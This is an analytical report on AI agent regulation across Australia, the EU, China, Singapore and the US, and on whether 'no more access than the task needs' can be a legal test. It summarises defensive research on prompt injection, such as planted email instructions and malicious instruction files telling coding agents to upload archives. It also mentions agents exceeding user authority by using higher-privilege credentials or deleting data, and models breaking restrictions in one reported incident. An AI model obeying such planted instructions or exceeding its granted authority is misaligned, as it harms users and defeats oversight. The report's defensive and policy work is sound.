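Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework requires federal departments to apply the manual. Other organisations need not apply it unless a law, direction or contract requires them to. Within a department, an official can accept the risk of leaving a control out. Departments report on their own compliance and face no fine for failing to comply, so outside enforcement is weak.

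The control is also limited in precision, because it points to a whole list and doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. As introduced, it doesn't name an edition of the list either. If OWASP's volunteers rewrote the entry on excessive agency, they would change what Australian departments have to mitigate without any official deciding on it. For this reason, governments that refer to outside standards in law usually name the edition.

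### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most prominent legal rule about how far an AI system may act alone. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight must suit the system's "risks, level of autonomy and context of use."

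"Autonomy" here describes the system in its setting, not only the model's ability, as it does in Singapore's framework. The provider must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The overseer should also stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much, a weakness that appears in OWASP's list for agents as "human-agent trust exploitation".

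Most of this concerns what a person must be able to do, and it rarely sets a point at which the system must wait. A hiring agent could reject a hundred applicants before its overseer intervened, as long as the overseer had the means to intervene. Article 14 is much stricter when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police, border and asylum work is exempt. This requirement limits the system's autonomy, and an investigator could establish a breach by counting the confirmations.

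Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be able to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality, but has no rule about what permissions a system should have on other systems. A provider might narrow an agent's access to comply, or might argue that better filtering is enough.

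Neither article is binding yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, national authorities will be able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The articles would probably still not cover the mailbox assistant or the stock agent, because neither serves a high-risk purpose.

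### China's test of user authorisation

China issued its first policy document devoted to agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, on 8 May 2026. It came jointly from the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its definition of agents, as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, does not mention language models. It covers systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

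The passage on decisions matters most for access and autonomy. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers and others should distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say over the agent's autonomous actions, and agents must not "exceed the scope of user authorization".

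The Chinese wording differs from least privilege. Suppose a user lets an agent read, send and delete mail, then asks it only for a summary. The agent has far more access than the task needs, so OWASP would call its permissions excessive before it did anything. Under the Chinese wording, the problem arises when the agent does something the user did not authorise. The UK guide's glossary made a similar change by defining excessive agency as acting beyond the system's intended scope.

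The Opinions come closer to the practitioners' advice on autonomy, because the middle category amounts to an approval step. They don't specify which decisions belong in that category. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans by itself, and expects such product features to become regulatory questions. For now, companies have to find an answer in another rule or decide for themselves.

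The Opinions also propose treating sectors differently. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators would decide where agents may be used, and apply filing requirements, tests and recalls. Office work and entertainment would rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The rules for sensitive sectors could give legal force to limits on agents' tasks, which the Five Eyes agencies only advised.

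Most of the text sets out plans for future rules. It calls for research on permission management, stronger security management of interfaces and extension tools, and mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. The points on security set no fines. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the official English announcement, calls the document "guidelines". It therefore binds companies only weakly at present, although three powerful regulators can put it into effect through the licences and filings they control.

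There is little evidence of borrowing from OWASP. In an interview that Sinocism also translated, an official of the Cyberspace Administration cited agents' "high autonomy and elevated permissions" as sources of risk, and also mentioned the danger of unauthorised actions. Autonomy and permissions are two of OWASP's three root causes, but the words are too common to show where the idea came from.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can restrict an agent through computing quotas, credit ceilings and access permissions, or shut it down. The argument fails if an agent can break the restrictions, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident.

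### Consent to control other apps

In November 2026, MIIT issued a narrower and much firmer text on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices that manufacturers sell with a preinstalled agent. China has long required such equipment to have a network access licence, and the ministry used this power to regulate agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) lists permission calls and task execution among the matters the ministry wants managed more strictly.

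The ministry was already licensing these products. In late August, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which runs the Doubao Mobile Assistant, became the first agent phone to receive approval, and four more followed on 29 September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). Three of those four were models from Honor's Magic 9 series.

The notice contains one precise rule about what an agent may access. App stores must have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. Without that declaration, an agent may not force its way into the app. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article republished on the financial news site 东方财富网, describes this as a boundary on calls between apps.

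If a user asks a phone's agent to order a taxi, the agent may open the taxi company's app only if the company has consented. An inspector can check whether the company has declared its consent without deciding what the task needs. In the gym-booking incident, a comparable rule would have let the gym exclude agents altogether, if its booking service was an app covered by the rule.

The rule is precise, but it does not take into account whether an agent needs access to an app. An agent asked to order a taxi may be barred from the only app that can do it, while a flashlight assistant could be allowed to operate a banking app whose developer had consented. That consent lets the agent into the app but does not by itself determine whether it may then read a balance, transfer money or close the account. The rule gives app developers a veto, which protects their businesses as well as their customers,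 but users still need some other protection against an agent with too much access.

The rest of the notice deals with how the ministry keeps track of agents.

- Manufacturers must have the fit between agent and device verified during network access testing, and keep the device consistent with the licensed version. They must report major changes to the ministry and have the device tested as required, as National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports.
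- Each agent should have a unique identity code modelled on China's national standards for connecting agents. There are seven of these standards, one of them on how agents call tools.
- A manufacturer that upgrades an agent over the air must send the ministry a plan, which covers the timing, scale, users affected and safeguards. It later submits a report, and experts assess the upgrade before the company formally offers it to users.
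- App stores may not distribute agent versions that are incompatible with a device. Products with security problems have to be corrected by a deadline or removed, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), a republished Shanghai Securities News report.

The review of upgrades addresses a weakness shown in the Five Eyes agencies' example of a procurement agent, whose owner checked its permissions only at deployment. An update can give a phone's agent new abilities. Under the notice, the ministry at least learns of the update and can object.

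For manufacturers, the notice is high on obligation and delegation, because they need the licence and the ministry controls it. The notice is precise about app consent and upgrade filings, but less so about permissions, where press accounts of it give no measure of what counts as excessive. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that independent security audits should become a mandatory national standard for agents entering the network. The notice does not cover a company's own procurement agent running on a server.

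The phrase closest to OWASP's category comes from the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a research institute, rather than from the ministry. On 6 November the institute listed autonomous action beyond authority among ten risks of agents. In its description, an agent finds and uses credentials with higher privileges without asking the user, leaves no record of approval, and may delete or deploy something as a result. The description combines excessive permissions with excessive autonomy but, like the Opinions, covers only cases where the agent has exceeded its authority.

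China's voluntary guidance also now covers agents at greater length. In September 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. The committee presents the framework as a way to build consensus on good practice, so it creates no duty by itself.

Courts can also create binding rules. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable only if it was at fault. Official commentary on the opinion holds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care that developers and providers owe. This binding but imprecise duty would require more care from a company that lets its agent act unsupervised than from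 one whose agent asks first.

### Financial supervision and government purchasing

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents as well as older kinds of model. MAS guidelines are statements of good practice, and an institution that departs from them commits no offence, but MAS may consider the departure when assessing the institution's risk. Banks therefore have a strong reason to comply, even though their legal obligation is low.

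MAS also issues binding notices, and those on cyber hygiene require institutions to secure every administrative account against unauthorised access or use. A bank would break this rule if it left an agent's administrator password unprotected, but might not if it deliberately gave the agent the account, because the agent's use would then be authorised. The notices therefore protect administrative accounts from intruders but leave the question of who should have one mostly to guidelines.

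As a customer, the US government could also impose limits on agents. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it acquires and to apply that framework to contractors through its procurement rules. Congress was concerned about threats such as theft, tampering and insiders. The act sets no limit on an agent's access, so any limit would have to come from the framework or the contracts written under it.

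Two White House memoranda have covered civilian agencies' purchase and use of AI since April 2025. The one on buying AI deals mainly with competition, data rights and performance. The one on using AI requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", meaning uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Where practicable, agencies must also provide a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. These requirements on autonomy are binding, but each agency decides what is suitable. They add no access limit beyond the one agencies already have through FISMA.

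### Laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds companies that train the most powerful models, with the heaviest duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. Like the EU's code, it addresses catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One such risk is that a model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

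SB 53 does not forbid a company to run a model that way, but the company has to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses internally that might get around oversight. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a developer could make least privilege binding on itself, for example by promising in its framework that internal research agents would never have write access to model weights. Giving them that access would then be a violation that the attorney general could prove from an account setting. The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to apply "appropriate" access controls is much harder to break. A customer that connects a finished model to its own database has no duty under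 the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits would strengthen delegation, because someone outside the company would compare its conduct with its promises, but the company would still choose what to promise about agents' access.

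Three proposals in Congress go further, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These powers apply to the model itself and don't cover the access a customer later gives it.

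The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, bears most directly on everyday agents. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The gym member whom an agent removed from a waiting list might be one. This liability would give developers a reason to build in approval steps and limit default permissions, but it would not specify the limits.

### The instruments compared

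| Instrument | Party bound | Wording on access or autonomy | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA, with FIPS 200 and SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | Only the access that assigned tasks require, from moderate-impact systems upwards | Authorising officials, inspectors general | In force |
| US safeguarding clauses, with SP 800-171 for defence | Contractors | Covers "processes acting on behalf of authorized users"; least privilege for controlled information | Contracting agencies, Justice Department | In force |
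| EU Regulation 2024/1774 (DORA) | Financial firms | "need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege" | Financial supervisors | In force |
| EU Regulation 2024/2690 (NIS2) | Cloud, marketplace and other digital companies | "need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties" | National authorities | In force |
| Australia's Information Security Manual | Federal departments | Privileged access limited to need; mitigate OWASP's Top 10 for language models | Department heads, through self-reporting | In force as government policy |
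| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers for biometric matches | Oversight suited to the "level of autonomy"; two people confirm a biometric match; no permission limit | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 at the earliest |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Financial institutions, without legal obligation | Management of AI risks, including those of agents | MAS, through supervision | Guidelines with no penalty for breach |
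| China's Implementation Opinions | Mainly addressed to regulators and industry | Agents must not "exceed the scope of user authorization" | Cyberspace and sector regulators | Issued May 2026; no fines in its security provisions |
| China's notice on agent devices | Device makers, agent developers, app stores | No forced calls to an app whose developer has not consented | MIIT | Issued; announced 6 November 2026 |
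| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Pentagon, then its contractors | Security framework for AI; no access limit in the act | Pentagon | Enacted December 2025 |
| White House memoranda on AI | Civilian agencies | Human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Agencies, White House budget office | Issued April 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | None, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks | Attorney general | In force |
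| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No general limit on an agent's permissions | State authorities | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No general limit on an agent's permissions; independent audits | State authorities | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Frontier developers | Main measures concern models; SAFE AI adds liability for unintended actions | Proposed Commerce Department regulator | Not law |

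## Whether "no more than the task needs" can work as a legal test

Several access laws already limit an account to what its task requires, but they let the organisation judge what that is. The practitioners' standard can work as a legal test for AI agents only if an inspector can check that judgement and sometimes reject it. The argument that inspectors can do this has five premises.

1. A company can state an agent's task in advance.
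2. The access the agent needs follows from that statement.
3. An inspector can compare the access the company granted with the access the agent needs.
4. The company can limit the agent's autonomy in the same way.
5. Agents that meet the test do less harm.

Without a stated task, nobody can work out what access the agent needs, so the inspector has nothing to compare its actual access with. If the premise about autonomy is the only one that fails, a law could still limit access.

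### Stating the task in advance

The test is easy to apply to an agent with one job. The wholesaler could define its stock agent's task as "tell staff what is in stock", and the agent would need to read only one table.

The test is much harder to apply to general-purpose assistants. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. But the user may next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A company that had to cover all such requests in one statement might write "help with software development", which would justify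 almost any permission.

The test is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says a language model can perform so many functions that it "represents all possible programs at once".

The best reply is to define the task when the user makes a request and issue credentials for that request only. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold a small baseline of permissions and borrow others temporarily, within an "envelope" that its owner sets in advance. A ceiling would rule out dangerous combinations whatever the task. For example, an agent that had read both untrusted content and sensitive data in a session could not send anything out. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a similar design for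 companies, with a ceiling for each role and a classifier that infers the current task. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well their approach would work in practice. Still, a law could require a company to declare the envelope and ceiling beforehand and record which request justified each temporary permission.

Some needs emerge only during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in Alice's email. At first the agent only needs to find the email. Its instructions are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, which takes three more tools. An attacker could create a need for extra tools in the same way, by putting instructions in an email.

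Progent, which sits between the agent and its tools, keeps a list of permitted tool calls, including details such as the recipient. A language model proposes changes to the list, and a logic solver determines whether each change widens the agent's access. Narrower lists take effect automatically, while wider ones need approval. In one benchmark, only 6 per cent of the changes widened access, so a person would have few to review, though they might not review them carefully. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted about 93 per cent of permission prompts, as Tu and Tu (2026) note in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*.

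### Deriving the access from the task

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that a task may have several smallest sets of permissions, although "no more than the task needs" suggests that it has only one. Xu treats a task T as the set of operations it requires, and writes A(F) for all the operations that a set of permissions F allows. F is sufficient if it allows everything the task requires (T ⊆ A(F)). A sufficient set F is minimal if no other sufficient set G allows strictly less (A(G) ⊊ A(F)). Two sufficient sets can both be minimal when each allows something the other does not.

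Xu applied these definitions to the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, had more than one minimal set, compared with 3.2 per cent of Google tasks. For the Google task of reading basic information about a project in BigQuery, a data service, one minimal permission allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The other allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something. Which permission is smaller therefore depends on whether an inspector worries more about reach or about damage. For a Microsoft task, one minimal permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11, yet Microsoft gives both the same privilege level.

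Xu generated the tasks from the tables instead of observing agents at work, so the percentages do not show how often real agents face such a choice. But the finding affects how a legislature should word a rule, because some tasks would have no clear answer if the rule demanded "the smallest" set of permissions. The rule could instead let an inspector fail a company whenever another sufficient set allows strictly less than the one the company chose. The company could still pass after picking the permission with 355 endpoints over the one with 11, so it should also have to record the alternatives and explain its choice. Xu similarly recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

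Even a minimal permission may be too broad. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to transfer $100 to Bob. An ordinary OAuth permission lets the bank check only whether the agent may make transfers, so the agent could send any amount to anyone. In the paper's system, PAuth, each service works out from the user's request which call to expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, and Citi reports $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but not a $101 payment. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls. But it assumes that the request is unambiguous and that each service has a language model that translates it correctly, so everyday requests would be harder to handle.

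Language models have been unreliable at working out permissions by themselves. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on 120 realistic tasks for which people had reviewed the correct permissions. The models often left out permissions the task required and granted others it did not need. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. A company should therefore not be able to pass a legal test merely by showing that a model chose the permissions.

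### Comparing granted access with needed access

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran a check much like the one an inspector would need. For connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, they calculated the smallest set of permissions that would support each connector's listed actions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for permissions covering 50 of the service's operations, when permissions covering 32 would have been enough. For Google Calendar, the figures were 12 and 5. These permissions allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails and events, although its interface advertised the connectors as read-only. The companies may have changed the connectors since, but the comparison shows that outsiders can find excess permissions. The same method would not find excess functions, because it treats every listed action as necessary.

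Another way to establish need is to remove a permission and see whether the agent still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that coding agents read when they work on a project. In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but an instruction file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside computer. Aletheia runs the task with all the permissions the file requests, then again with one removed, such as the connection to that computer. If the resulting code passes the same tests both times, the task did not need the permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, it took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file.

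An inspector could feasibly run such a test, but success is easier to define for code than for tasks like handling complaints. The result also applies only to the tested task. Removing permissions one at a time can mislead when two tools do the same job, because the agent can do the task without either one but not without both. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by measuring how removing different combinations of tools changes the chance of success, then estimating the effect of untested combinations.

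The comparison should penalize too little access as well as too much, or an agent that cannot do anything would get a perfect score. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) counts both refusing necessary access and granting too much as failures of least privilege. A law need not punish a company for deploying a useless agent, but a certificate of good access control should mean that the agent can do its job.

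Agents that operate a computer through its screen are the hardest to inspect because their one main tool works with any application that has a graphical interface, as *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) explains. Neither MiniScope nor Progent covers them. An inspector could instead examine the agent's surroundings, such as its user account, the installed applications and the network addresses it can reach. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes strict limits of this kind for agents with ordinary tools, where the operating system's core gives the agent channels only to the functions its task needs. But such limits cannot allow one button on a page and block another. If a website lets a customer both view and cancel an order, an agent logged in as that customer can do both unless the site offers an account with fewer permissions.

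### A hypothetical refund agent

Suppose a retailer gives a refund agent 12 functions, and logs show that the agent used five of them in a month. An inspector might conclude that the seven unused functions, 58 per cent of the total, were excessive. Security companies already publish figures like this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1 per cent of their permissions.

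The ratio is too high as a measure of excess in this case. One of the unused functions retrieves delivery records for disputes with card companies, which arise only a few times a year. The agent needs that function even though no dispute came up that month, so at most six functions, or 50 per cent, are unnecessary.

The ratio also doesn't measure the main danger. Most of the risk comes from one of the five used functions, which issues refunds. Because the agent uses it every day, it counts as fully justified, even if the agent can send any amount to any card. If the retailer removed the six unnecessary functions, the unused share would fall to 1 of 6, or 17 per cent, but an attacker could issue fraudulent refunds as easily as before. If the retailer instead capped each refund at the price of the order, the potential loss would fall while the ratio stayed at 58 per cent. The retailer could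 even reduce the ratio to zero by having the agent call every function once a month.

A better test would record why the agent needs each function and how the retailer limits its use. Four of the 12 entries might look like this:

| Function | Used that month | Evidence of need | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Routine cases fail without it | Only the order in question |
| Issue a refund | Yes | Routine cases fail without it | Original payment card only, up to the order's price, with a person's approval above $200 |
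| Retrieve delivery records | No | Simulated disputes fail without it | Only while a dispute is open |
| Change a customer's bank details | No | Routine cases and simulated disputes succeed without it | Remove the function |

The evidence of need comes from removing a function and running both common and rare cases, not from counting past use. The limit on refunds requires a check on the details of every call. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that does, allowing a payment or message only if the user's request names the destination or the organisation's directory contains it. Even a system that authorises every call correctly can leave an agent with access it no longer needs. *CreepScope*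 (2026) examines this problem, which the time limit on delivery records addresses.

The record should also state the largest possible loss. If the agent can issue 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each without approval, it can lose at most $10,000 a day that way. An inspector can check both limits in the settings.

### Limiting autonomy

What a task needs does not set a useful limit on autonomy. The retailer's agent needs the right to issue refunds, but it does not need to issue them on its own, since a person could approve each one. Taken literally, the test would allow almost no autonomy, and the agent would save little work. Companies grant autonomy because it is convenient, and a description of the task cannot determine how much risk that convenience is worth.

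A list of each agent's permissions can also miss what several agents can do together, a problem *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses. For example, one agent may read customer files while another publishes web pages. Each might pass inspection, but if the first can send text to the second, together they can publish customer data without anyone seeing it first.

A law could deal with autonomy through risk tiers instead. It could draw on factors like Singapore's to list actions that always require approval, such as those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or exceed a set sum. An inspector could then check whether the software blocks those actions until someone approves them. A legislature or regulator would have to choose the tiers, so the premise that a company can limit autonomy "in the same way" as access is wrong. The resulting rule could still be precise and binding,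 but it would not ensure that whoever approved an action had examined it.

### Whether meeting the test reduces harm

The best evidence concerns prompt injection. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading content that may contain an attacker's instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. For these tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every request for wider access. When a person reviewed the requests properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

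The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is vulnerable to prompt injection. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it, so outside limits prevent fewer attacks when the model itself is more resistant. A defence that removed whole tools without checking how they were called stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. An inspector who looked only at a list of an agent's functions would therefore miss much of the benefit of checking the details of calls.

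Limits enforced outside the model also depend on complete rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated an attacker in full control of the model, and 18 attacks succeeded despite the limits. Four of them succeeded because the rules had omitted a dangerous combination of tools.

Relying on the model to choose low-privilege tools is riskier. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30 per cent of cases, although Claude 4.6 Sonnet rarely did. Failed calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 cases, but in another 35 it used one after trying two low-privilege tools.

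Tu and Tu trained a small model to avoid unnecessary access, which raised the share of runs it completed safely from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent. The share that succeeded but used excess access fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. These figures come from the best of three training attempts, and on a smaller set of tasks the other two reached only about 86 per cent safe success. Tu and Tu recommend such training as an addition to outside limits, not as a replacement.

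Strict limits can make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports tests of 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security rules, such as restricted network access and read-only files. The strictest rules reduced task success by up to 18.3 percentage points and raised costs by up to 167.3 per cent. Blocked agents often kept trying until time ran out or produced a wrong solution. The type of rule matters too. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 62.5 per cent of legitimate AgentDojo tasks under rules for individual actions and their details, but only 33.2 per cent under rules that tracked how trustworthy and confidential all its information was. Both sets of rules ran on the same enforcement software.

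All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much money or data companies would save. Most of the tests also involve attacks rather than honest mistakes. For example, a refund agent could pass every access test and still pay the wrong customer $50.

### Binding criteria or flexible guidance

The strongest argument for a binding test is that companies have weak reasons to limit access voluntarily. Broad permissions save them work, and customers may bear part of any resulting loss. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), only 9 of 35 developers described controlling what data or tools their agents could access. The sample is small, but even a leading company, OpenAI, asked for more access through ChatGPT's connectors than the product needed. A binding rule would also protect careful companies from competitors that skip the work of limiting access.

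Supporters of flexible guidance can reply that nobody has settled on a good measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed criteria for evaluating least-privilege systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. A regulator that chose too early might pick a measure like the share of permissions left unused, and companies would then improve the ratio instead of reducing the risk. The same action can also be necessary for one task and excessive for another, as *SkillScope* (2026) emphasises, so a uniform list of permissions would fit many agents badly.

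A binding access rule is most practical for agents with a fixed purpose, such as the refund agent. A law could require the company to write down the task, test whether the agent can do without each permission, and cap high-risk actions. An inspector could fail the company for a missing record, a missing cap or a permission that the tests showed to be unnecessary. For general-purpose assistants, a more realistic rule would require companies to declare the limits of the assistant's access and make its permissions temporary.

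Companies could still describe their agents' tasks broadly to justify broad access, so some limits should not depend on need. A law could forbid agents from combining untrusted content, sensitive data and the ability to send information out unless a person approves each message. The mailbox assistant could then not forward confidential emails without approval, even if its developer said that sending mail was part of its task.
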